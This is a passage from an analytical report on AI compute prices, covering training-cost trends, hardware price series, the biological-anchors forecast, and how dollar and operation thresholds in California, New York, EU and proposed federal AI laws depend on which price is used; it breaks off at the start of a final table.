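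The two factors in the first equation also affect each other. When developers compete for a limited number of chips, some of the extra spending raises prices instead of buying more computing. Multiplying Anthropic's spending growth by the 49 percent trend gives computing growth of about sixfold a year. Yet the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic can outgrow the market for a while by taking a larger share of it, but a forecast that extends both trends for a decade would give the company more chips than the industry makes.

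### Growth in training costs

The second equation works in the opposite direction, because cheaper hardware lowers the cost of a given training run. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Five more years at that rate would make a run 3,125 times as large. Its cost would rise 840-fold if compute per dollar grew 30 percent a year, and 430-fold if it grew 49 percent. If today's run costs $500 million, the larger run would cost about $420 billion at the slower rate and $210 billion at the faster one.

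Both sums are so large that the trend in compute would probably end before spending reached either one. An earlier forecast, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, treated $233 billion, about 1 percent of US GDP in 2021, as an important threshold for the cost of a single training run.

Analysts can also extrapolate training costs directly. Published growth rates differ:

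| Cost measure | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, ownership cost | 2.4x | 80x |
| Cottier and colleagues, cloud prices (revised) | 2.5x | 98x |
| Cottier and colleagues, cloud prices (first version) | 2.6x | 119x |
| Cottier and colleagues, ownership cost without TPUs | About 3x | About 240x |
| Epoch AI's dashboard, November 2026 | 3.5x | 525x |

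The first version of the study by Cottier and colleagues, from May 2024, gave 2.6x a year for cloud prices, and the revised version gives 2.5x. Over five years, the original cloud rate produces costs about 50 percent higher than the ownership rate does, but this gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either rate. The 90 percent interval for the ownership rate is 2.0x to 2.9x a year, which compounds to between 32x and 205x over five years. Cottier and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the ownership rate and the revised cloud rate.

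Growth was significantly faster when the researchers left out models trained on TPUs, whose prices they had to estimate. This also removed almost half of the 41 models, so the faster growth may be partly due to which models remained.

The assumed rate of depreciation has little effect on how fast estimated costs grow. Cottier and colleagues tested a rate of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, about twice their main assumption. The higher rate raised estimated costs by 30 percent on average but did not significantly change their growth rate, because it raised the estimates for old and new models alike.

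The starting cost affects the forecast more than the choice between annual growth rates of 2.4x and 2.5x. Cottier and colleagues started from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 and projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. If they had used the widely reported cloud estimate of $78 million and the cloud growth rate, the date would have been about the end of 2025. A forecaster who combined the cloud estimate for GPT-4 with ownership estimates for later models would understate growth, because ownership estimates are lower than cloud estimates.

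### Training costs since 2024

Costs have risen unevenly since the first version of that study. Epoch AI's table of training costs, which uses ownership cost in 2023 dollars, shows these records:

| Model | Published | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | $50 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $500 million |

The record cost rose by only about 18 percent a year from GPT-4 to Llama 3.1, then tenfold in the next year. Over the whole period it grew about 3x a year. Grok 4 cost well above the $300 million that the trend of 2.4x a year implied for its release date. One model is weak evidence that the trend has sped up, especially since these estimates can be off by a factor of three or four.

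The record may not have risen much since then. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* used Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and found that the cost of a frontier run had grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, about the level Grok 4 had already reached. The most likely reason is that developers disclose too little for anyone to estimate the cost of newer models. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Those totals include experiments and the cost of serving customers, so they don't show what any single run cost, but it would be surprising if training budgets had stopped growing.

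Epoch AI's cost table still gives a growth rate of 2.4x a year, while its dashboard gives 3.5x. The table's rate covers many kinds of AI model since 2016, and the dashboard's mainly covers frontier language models since 2020, which probably explains most of the difference.

Mixing the two samples produces a false hardware trend. Dividing the fivefold growth in training compute by 2.4 suggests that compute per dollar more than doubles every year, faster than in any of the long-run hardware series. Dividing by 3.5 gives a gain of 43 percent a year, close to the trends for 16-bit speed and for chips sold since 2023.

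### The biological-anchors forecast

The best-known forecast built on the first equation is the 2020 biological-anchors report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would profoundly change the economy. She estimated the compute required from comparisons with things such as the human brain, a human lifetime and evolution, then forecast hardware prices, spending and improvements in algorithms.

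Cotra's hardware price was a cloud rental price, about $1 an hour for an Nvidia V100. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes three corrections that Cotra made in 2022. Large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, the newer A100 was two to three times as powerful as the V100, and utilization had risen from about a third to a half. Together the corrections raised her estimate of computing per dollar by a factor of 6 to 13.5. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, so the correction for large buyers alone equaled 2.5 to 4 years of hardware progress.

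Hadshar compared Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, answered similar questions. The tournament asked about a chip's retail price at release, not the price a large customer pays:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
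| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |

Hadshar attributes most of the fivefold gap in FLOP per dollar to large buyers' discounts. The halving times also measure different things, because Cotra included gains specific to machine learning that the superforecasters' question didn't cover. These gains include shorter number formats and chips for which moving data makes up less of the cost.

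With Cotra's inputs, the model gave a 46 percent chance that enough compute would be affordable by 2050. With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance fell to about 20 percent, and the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to around 2090. Hardware prices account for only part of that change. By 2050, the different price assumptions lead to an 80-fold gap in computing per dollar, while the spending assumptions lead to a gap of about 3,700-fold, ignoring Cotra's cap on spending at 1 percent of GDP. Hadshar also identifies spending growth as the biggest driver.

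Whether Cotra's hardware forecast or the superforecasters' was more accurate depends on how one measures the price. In 2023, Hadshar compared both forecasts with an Epoch AI estimate and concluded that Cotra's would prove closer. An H100 bought at its 2025 price of $26,000 and run at peak speed for four years delivers 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, a little above Cotra's forecast. At an ownership cost of $2.04 an hour and 50 percent utilization, the same chip delivers about 9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, close to the superforecasters' figure. Adjusting for inflation would raise both results somewhat, but not enough to settle which forecast was better.

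Cotra considered her hardware forecasts the least reliable numbers in her report, but her forecast of algorithmic progress turned out to cause more error. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close. But she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and later estimates put the gain at 200 percent.

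### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023 and got a median date of 2043 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the work people do. In 2025, John Crox replaced the inputs with Epoch AI's estimates, including its estimate of hardware prices. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model then gave a date of 2030.

The updated inputs imply that effective compute, which counts both added computing and more efficient algorithms, grows 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, the forecast is not very sensitive to hardware prices. Lowering the annual hardware gain from 49 to 30 percent would reduce the growth to 9.3-fold and delay a milestone five years away by about four months. Removing the hardware gain would delay it by a year. Both delays assume that spending and algorithms keep improving at the same pace. If either slows, the hardware assumption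 has a larger effect.

Forecasts can also start from physical supply. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many AI agents could run at once on the chips shipped through 2027. The calculation, summarized in *The finances of AI*, starts with the supply of high-bandwidth memory and uses benchmarks of how efficiently chips serve models. The estimate is 33 million to 171 million agents with frontier models, or billions with efficient open models.

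An error in the price of a chip doesn't directly change the number of agents, because that number depends on memory and not on a budget. The price does affect the cost of an hour of an agent's work, which the study also estimates, but those estimates span a more than fivefold range for frontier models. Hardware trends of 30 and 49 percent a year would take 12 years to diverge that much, so for a forecast that ends in 2027, how efficiently chips serve models matters far more than which price series is right.

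### How much progress to credit to algorithms

The price of a given level of AI performance falls when hardware gets cheaper, when algorithms need less computing, and when competition cuts profit margins. To isolate the effect of algorithms, researchers have to remove the other two effects, which requires a hardware price series.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices that companies charged for using AI models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the cost of running the whole test. They then estimated how fast this cost fell for a given score, using a regression:

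log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time + error

The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly fall in price with performance held constant. The main analysis includes only models that no earlier model beat on both price and score.

Estimating a separate trend for open-weight models reduces the effect of profit margins. Any company can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of the computing. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 4.60 a year for open models and 5.32 for all models.

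For hardware, Gundlach and colleagues used an Epoch AI trend of 30 percent a year and treated it as a fall in price. They therefore multiplied 4.60 by 0.70, which gives 3.22. But the title of their source describes a 30 percent rise in performance per dollar, which is a price fall of only 23 percent. Dividing 4.60 by 1.30 gives 3.54. Other hardware series give other answers:

| Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Yearly progress credited to algorithms | Hardware's share of the price fall (in logarithms) |
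|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60x | 0% |
| 30% | 3.54x | 17% |
| 43%, equal to the published adjustment | 3.22x | 23% |
| 49%, chips sold 2023–2025 | 3.09x | 26% |
| 69%, speed in the shortest number format | 2.72x | 34% |

The published adjustment happens to be close to the result from Epoch AI's newer 49 percent trend, which also matches the period better. However, that trend is adjusted for inflation, and the prices of AI models appear not to be. The nominal rate of 45 percent gives 3.17x.

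The calculation should use the change in what model hosts paid for computing, but none of these series measures exactly that. A host that kept renting H100s gained only from falling rents, while one that switched to Blackwell chips also gained from better hardware.

The choice of price series doesn't overturn the finding that algorithms contributed more than hardware, at least for this sample. The regression estimate of 4.60 is also less certain than the hardware adjustment, with a 90 percent interval of 2.2 to 9.6. When the trend is weaker, however, the adjustment can reverse the result. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, not just those that improved on price or score, the price on GPQA-Diamond fell by a factor of only 1.21 a year, which without adjustment suggests modest progress. After their hardware adjustment the factor was 0.85, which would mean that algorithms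 got worse.

Counting operations instead of dollars avoids the problem. Conversable Economist, summarizing a 2026 paper by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, reports that the computing needed for a fixed level of AI has been falling by about two-thirds a year. That is a threefold gain a year, close to the adjusted estimates in the table.

Forecasters can introduce another error when they reuse these results. The 3.54x estimate for algorithms already excludes a 30 percent hardware gain. If forecasters combine it with a 49 percent hardware gain, they get 5.27x a year instead of the 4.60x in the data, and after five years their forecast is too high by a factor of about two. If they use the same hardware series to remove the gain and to add it back, the total stays at 4.60x, whichever series they choose.

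The split between hardware and algorithms still matters if progress in one slows and progress in the other doesn't. Suppose chips stop improving but algorithms keep improving at the same rate. The price of a given score then falls 3.1-fold a year if the 49 percent series was right, and 3.5-fold if the 30 percent series was. After five years, the two forecast prices differ by a factor of two.

### Trends fitted to a shortage or a glut

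A short price series can give almost any growth rate, depending on where it starts and ends. Epoch AI's data on chips sold from 2023 to 2025 contain all of these:

| Period | Gain in computing per dollar | Extrapolated over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to mid-2024 | 6% a year | 1.3x |
| 2024 purchases compared with 2023 | 23% | 2.8x |
| All 12 quarters | 49% a year | 7.3x |
| 2025 purchases compared with 2024 | 91% | 25x |

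The last row includes most of the one-time switch to Blackwell chips, and the first row covers a flat stretch between generations. A fair trend should start and end at the same stage of the product cycle, for example when a new generation reaches half of all spending.

Rents are a worse basis for forecasts, since they also move with shortages. One-year H100 rents rose 38 percent in the five months to March 2026. If that pace continued for five years, a fixed budget would buy a fiftieth as much computing. If B300 rents kept falling at their November 2026 pace for five years, the same budget would buy about 70 times as much. Both forecasts are clearly implausible, but one based on a year or two of rental data can contain a smaller error of the same kind that is harder to notice.

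A forecast can use the right trend but start from the wrong price. In late November 2026, the B300 rented for about twice its ownership cost. If a forecaster treats that rent as the normal price and assumes that computing per dollar grows 49 percent a year, the predicted date when a fixed budget buys any given amount of computing will be 1.7 years later than if the forecaster had started from ownership cost. With 30 percent growth, the difference is 2.6 years.

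It helps to forecast the hardware trend and the scarcity premium separately. For a company that rents, the growth in computing per dollar over five years is:

(1 + yearly hardware gain)^5 × (rent ÷ ownership cost today) ÷ (rent ÷ ownership cost in five years)

If compute per dollar of ownership cost grows 49 percent a year, it rises 7.3-fold in five years. If rents are twice the ownership cost today and stay that way, compute per dollar of rent also rises 7.3-fold. If rents fall to equal the ownership cost over those five years, it rises 14.7-fold, and if they fall below it, as they did for the H100 in late 2025, the increase is larger still.

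### Carrying the uncertainty into the result

Cotra's model used a single halving time for the price of computing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn argued that using fixed values for such important inputs made the model overconfident. A published interval around one trend doesn't solve this problem. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent a year compounds to between 4.7x and 12.6x over five years, which excludes the 3.7x that the 30 percent series gives.

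A forecaster can instead run the model many times and pick a price series at random in each run, giving more weight to series that suit the question. Each run should take the starting price and the growth rate from the same series, and use that series for the algorithmic adjustment. Otherwise some runs will combine a cloud price with a trend in chip prices, or count the same hardware gain twice.

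Suppose a startup with a fixed budget rents its chips at twice what they would cost to own. A forecaster weights the 30 and 49 percent series equally and gives both the same proportional uncertainty as Epoch AI's interval. The forecaster also assumes that between none and all of the rental premium will disappear within five years, with every proportional reduction equally likely. In the median forecast, the startup's computing power grows about 7-fold over those five years, with a 90 percent range of roughly 3-fold to 17-fold.

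The median happens to match the simple 49 percent forecast, but the range is much wider than it would be with Epoch AI's interval alone. The choice between the two series accounts for nearly half of the variance in the logarithm of the forecast, uncertainty about each trend for a little over a third, and the rental premium for the rest. If the startup owned its chips and the forecaster left out the premium, the median would fall to about 5, with a range of 2.5 to 11.

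## How the choice of price changes legal thresholds

Using the wrong price for compute may make a forecast date wrong by months or years, and in a law it can determine whether a developer has any duties. The California and New York legislatures have both passed AI bills with a dollar threshold for training costs, though neither threshold took effect.

### Laws that named a price

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed on September 29, 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would have covered a model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated that cost from the average cloud price at the start of training, using their own reasonable assessment of that price (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation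 for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

An earlier draft of SB 1047 had no dollar test. According to thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, it covered models trained with 10^26 operations and any model expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. The final bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

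From 2026, both dollar amounts would have risen each year with California's consumer price index. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation counts but not the dollar amounts, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a similar pair of tests. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) reports that a frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. According to DLA Piper (2025), a smaller model also qualified if its developer trained it on a frontier model's output (distillation) and spent more than $5 million on compute. *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, paraphrases its definition of compute cost as the published market price of cloud compute, as reasonably assessed by whoever does the training.

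The act applied to "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A developer with one model above the main threshold had already spent that much, so the spending total mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled.

New York's governor signed the act on December 19, 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The text she signed still had the dollar tests, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the 2026 amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue-based one. The act now covers the same models as California's current law, SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).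 The change should also remove the $5 million test, because SB 53 has no rule on distillation.

Older summaries of legal thresholds can be out of date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists $100 million of compute spending as New York's test, but the amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does not include that test.

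### Pricing a run of 10^26 operations

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilization it does about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million GPU-hours. The run costs $100 million if a GPU-hour costs about $1.42.

| Price used | Per H100-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership, loss of value only, year-old hardware | $1.07 | $75 million |
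| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $119 million |
| Ownership, with capital, power and facility costs | $2.04 | $143 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $165 million |
| Neoclouds and marketplaces, spring 2026 | $2.60 | $183 million |
| Hyperscalers' posted price, spring 2026 | $7.40 | $520 million |

Only the first row, which uses ownership cost, falls below the dollar threshold, and SB 1047 didn't allow developers to use ownership cost. At every cloud price in the table, a run that exceeded the operation threshold also exceeded the dollar threshold, so the dollar threshold would not have exempted any developer who trained on H100s at 40 percent utilization.

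A more efficient developer could have stayed under the threshold, though. At 50 percent utilization, the same run takes 56 million hours and costs $96 million at the October 2025 contract price. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could also lower the cost. If it speeds up training by a third, as it did in Nvidia's test on newer chips, a run that would have had 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic costs $90 million. In both cases the developer performs the same number of operations and presumably gets a similar model, but the law no longer applies.

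The dollar test matters more on newer chips. A B200 has a 16-bit peak of about 2,250 trillion operations per second, so at 40 percent utilization the run takes about 31 million hours and exceeds SB 1047's $100 million threshold if the price is above $3.24 an hour. Ornn's spot price for the B200 rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April, raising the cost of the run from $71 million to $153 million. SB 1047's test would have exempted a developer who started the run in early March but covered one who started it seven weeks later.

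The developer could also have chosen between price trackers, which often report different prices. Silicon Data's B200 price was already just under $5 in January, more than twice Ornn's figure for early March. Both companies publish market prices, so the developer could have defended either figure as a reasonable assessment.

For fine-tuning, by contrast, the $10 million condition had almost no effect. Performing 3 × 10^25 operations takes about 21 million H100-hours. The total stays below $10 million only if each hour costs less than 47 cents, which is about what it costs to power and house a chip its owner has already written off.

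Using cloud prices also removed the cost advantage of companies that make their own chips. Training Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $30 million based on hardware ownership and $191 million at cloud prices, so only the cloud estimate exceeds $100 million. SB 1047 would have exempted the model either way, because its training took about 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the bill's compute threshold.

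### Why an inflation adjustment doesn't hold compute constant

SB 1047 would have adjusted its $100 million threshold for inflation each year. If consumer prices rose 3 percent a year, the threshold would reach $116 million after five years. It would keep its general purchasing power but buy a different amount of computing, because compute prices change at a different rate from consumer prices.

| Yearly gain in computing per dollar, after inflation | Computing the adjusted $100 million buys after five years | Threshold that would hold computing constant, in today's dollars |
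|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | $100 million |
| 30% | 3.7× | $27 million |
| 49% | 7.3× | $14 million |

A threshold that starts at 10^26 operations and rises 49 percent a year would reach 7.3 × 10^26 after five years without a vote by the legislature.

The adjustment for consumer inflation can also be too small. One-year H100 rents rose 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, so a developer needed $138 million to rent the computing power that $100 million had rented five months earlier. Consumer prices rose far less. Under a dollar test alone, smaller training runs would have come under the law just because chips were scarce.

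Whether a cost threshold should be adjusted by consumer prices depends on its purpose. If legislators want to spare projects that cost less than a certain amount, consumer prices are a reasonable choice, because they reflect what else the developer could have bought. If legislators want to cover models above a fixed amount of computing, they need a compute price index, but no suitable official one exists.

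Neither adjustment raises the threshold as fast as the largest training runs grow. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, the largest run would use about 3,000 times as much compute after five years. A threshold that rose 7.3-fold over the same period would cover a growing range of models below the frontier.

### Counting operations instead

Current laws do not use price in their compute thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all set their thresholds at 10^26 operations.

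*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes the fullest argument against dollar thresholds. It says a cost threshold is feasible but has "little upside", because it measures the same computing as an operation count and adds two problems. Regulators would have to correct for falling compute prices as well as better algorithms, and nobody has settled which costs to include.

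Prices can be an unreliable way to convert operations into dollars. One estimate puts the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million, which implies a price of $1 per H100-hour at 40 percent utilization, well below even the October 2025 contract rate. The same computing costs $16.5 million at $2.35 an hour and $52 million at the hyperscalers' posted price.

Operation counts have errors too, but smaller ones. A developer can count operations in two ways. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and utilization. The other method uses the model's design:

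training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the model's errors. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 percent more.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models with enough published information for both, and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The prices in the H100 table vary more, by a factor of 4.4 between the cheapest cloud contract and the most expensive posted rate. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both operation counts and that regulators use the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). If one method gives 0.85 × 10^26 operations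 and the other 1.19 × 10^26, the mean is just above 10^26, so a threshold of 10^26 covers the model.

A dollar test requires only a developer's chip-hours and a price per hour. The hardware method for counting operations also requires utilization, which is harder for an outsider to check. Dollar tests therefore have a practical advantage, but only if the law specifies which price to use.

SB 53 sets separate thresholds for training compute and company revenue. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer and has additional duties. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version set the revenue threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

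Revenue is easier to establish than compute cost, because companies already report it to investors or tax authorities. But it is a weak indicator of how powerful a company's models are. A startup that raises $5 billion and sells nothing can train a model using far more than 10^26 operations without becoming a large frontier developer. A threshold based on the dollar cost of compute would cover that startup.

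### How many models cross a fixed line

As compute gets cheaper, more companies can afford a run that crosses a fixed operation count. At an ownership cost of $2.04 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs $143 million. After five years, the same run will cost about $39 million in today's dollars if computing per dollar grows 30 percent a year, or about $20 million if it grows 49 percent a year. At the faster rate, a run at the EU's threshold would cost about $2 million, which a university or a small company might be able to pay.

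Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models will exceed each threshold. They started with the total compute used for AI and assumed it grows about 4.1-fold a year. For 2025 and 2026, they assigned 40 percent of that total to training released models, and for later years 30 percent. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when the largest models used most of the compute. In 2023, for example, models at least a tenth the size of the largest one used about 90 percent of the training compute.

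These are their median estimates of the total number of models above each line by the end of the year, with 90 percent intervals for 2028:

| Threshold (operations) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 (9–56) |

The number of models above 10^26 FLOP grows by 17 in 2026 and by 34 in 2028. A regulator with enough staff for 2026 could be badly understaffed by 2028.

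Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and all the actual model counts fell inside its 90 percent intervals. They had fitted the method to data that included those years, so this is weaker support than a test on new data would be. The intervals were also wide. The one for models above 10^23 operations in 2023 ran from 36 to 128, and the actual count was 54.

The number of companies a law would cover could be lower or higher than these totals. It could be lower because one developer may release several models, and some models will never be sold in the EU or the United States. It could be higher because the underlying database leaves out many less prominent models, and companies that modify an existing model may also have duties. Other projections are even less certain. Erben and colleagues' estimates of the number of models above 10^25 operations range from 25 to 2,007 across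 three dates from August 2025 to August 2026.

Adding a dollar test would slow the growth in coverage, and how much would depend on the price trend. Suppose $100 million bought exactly 10^26 operations at the end of 2025, and the dollar threshold rises with inflation. If computing per dollar grew 49 percent a year, a model would need 3.3 × 10^26 operations to be covered after three years. Interpolation between Kumar and Manning's medians puts about 24 of the new models in 2028 above that level, compared with 34 above the fixed threshold of 10^26. With 30 percent annual growth, the number would be about 27. If computing per dollar didn't grow, the dollar test would exempt none of the 34.

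A regulator can limit the number of models more directly by linking the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run would add a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. Erben and colleagues think regulators should examine a similar number, the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 operations and reviewing it twice a year.

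However, a threshold of this kind makes planning harder, because one company's training run can change another company's duties. It may also encourage leading developers to disclose or conceal the size of a run to move the threshold. And it would release a model from oversight when larger ones appear, even if the older model is still dangerous. With a fixed count, by contrast, better algorithms let developers build more capable models each year without crossing the threshold.

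### Which computing counts

Cost and compute thresholds both depend on which activities a developer has to include. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles. Under these, a developer should count all of a project's computing and technical costs, but leave out free resources that others have made public and work done only to reduce risks to society. It may use reasonable estimates but must explain them in an itemized report that auditors can check. Lawmakers should set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update both regularly.

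The main concern is that companies will move computing into whatever category the law exempts. One example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. The model had learned partly from the output of another DeepSeek model, R1, and the reported figure didn't include R1's training.

Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule. Computing counts if it directly changes the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the current state of that model. The two approaches give different answers for several common activities:

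| Activity | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Count | Count |
| Experiments and abandoned versions | Count | Leave out |
| Generating reusable training data with another model | Count | Leave out |
| Another model that teaches the final one | Count its training and use | Count only its use, if it no longer changes |
| Starting from someone else's free model | Leave out the earlier training | Count the largest model used |
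| Training done only for safety | Leave out, with a justification | Count |

The second row matters most. Cottier and colleagues report a median ratio of 2.2 between the computing used for a whole project and for its final run. At that ratio, a developer whose whole project is counted passes 10^26 operations with a final run of only about 4.5 × 10^25. This choice therefore changes the reach of a threshold more than the rise in H100 contract prices from October 2025 to March 2026 would.

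Erben and colleagues argue that abandoned experiments add more to general knowledge than to one model's abilities. That is plausible for small tests of a new idea, because the results may help several later models. It is less convincing when a developer trains five full-size versions and releases the best one, because the developer chose it by comparing it with the other four. A rule could count abandoned runs above a certain size and ignore smaller experiments. Auditing only the large runs would also be easier than auditing a full list of tests.

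Erben and colleagues would leave generated training data out of the count because developers can reuse it and auditors often can't tell which model produced it. But they acknowledge that the EU AI Act's explanatory text lists generating such data among the activities that improve a model before release, which suggests that it should be included.

The disagreement over safety work has smaller consequences. Casper and colleagues want to avoid discouraging work such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues reply that such work is hard to separate from work that makes a model more capable. Safety tests wouldn't count under either approach because they don't change a model's parameters, and safety training usually takes little computing. Erben and colleagues estimate that one main stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B used about 1 percent as much computing as the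 initial training, and safety would be only part of that stage.

Exempting small activities from detailed tracking can create a loophole. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip this tracking for activities that together use less than 20 percent of total operations, unless the regulator asks for it. A developer that used 1.15 × 10^26 operations could report 15 percent of them as minor and appear to be below 10^26. To catch false reports, they suggest comparing the two operation counts, asking cloud providers for usage records, protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported computing.

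Casper and colleagues would also change how the two thresholds work together. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both, so a developer could escape by staying below either one. They recommend that exceeding either should be enough:

| Training run | Operations | Cost | Covered if both are required | Covered if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200s at $2.31 an hour | Just over 10^26 | About $71 million | No | Yes |
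| H100s at $2.35 an hour | 7 × 10^25 | $115 million | No | Yes |
| H100s at $2.35 an hour | Just over 10^26 | About $165 million | Yes | Yes |

A developer can trade computing against cost through its choice of data. Data written by people is expensive but takes no computing, while data generated by a model is cheap but takes a great deal. A cost threshold accounts for this trade-off only if it includes the price of data. SB 1047 counted only the cost of computing, so it would have missed what a developer paid human writers.

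Letting either the cost test or the operation test trigger coverage makes price errors more serious, because a spike in hardware rents can extend the law to models that the legislature never meant to cover. A law that requires both tests still excludes any model below the operation threshold, however high the price.

### Dollar tests in Congress

Most federal proposals in 2026 have followed California in using a revenue threshold. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft released in June, would place its main duties on developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. That bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York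 and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors, was rewriting the bill that month so that it would override only state laws that are less strict. State thresholds could then remain important even if Congress passes the bill.

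The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day in July, brings back the $100 million test. Companies would have to be able to shut down AI systems whose development used computing worth more than that amount at current market prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security, rather than the developer, would determine the value. The requirement would apply only to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from such systems, and the government would update the definitions every year.

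This bill has no operation count, so the price alone determines how much computing a system needs to be covered. At 40 percent utilization, $100 million pays for these amounts:

| Chip and price per hour | Operations |
|---|---|
| H100, hyperscalers' posted price ($7.40) | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 ($2.35) | 6.1 × 10^25 |
| B200, spot, late April 2026 ($4.95) | 6.5 × 10^25 |
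| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 ($1.70) | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| B200, spot, early March 2026 ($2.31) | 1.4 × 10^26 |

The highest figure is about seven times the lowest. If a government official chooses the price, developers can't pick the most convenient one, but the official gains considerable power over which systems the law covers.

The word "current" could also make the Kill Switch Act's coverage change with compute prices. SB 1047 fixed the price at the start of training, so later price changes could not affect a model's status. If "current" instead means the price on the day someone applies the test, a system that cost $140 million could drop out of coverage if compute prices fell by 30 percent in a year. A later shortage could bring it back in. The revenue test would still limit the number of companies affected.

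### What a dollar test would have to specify

A workable test would have to settle at least these points in the law or in regulations:

| Point to settle | Example of the difference it makes |
|---|---|
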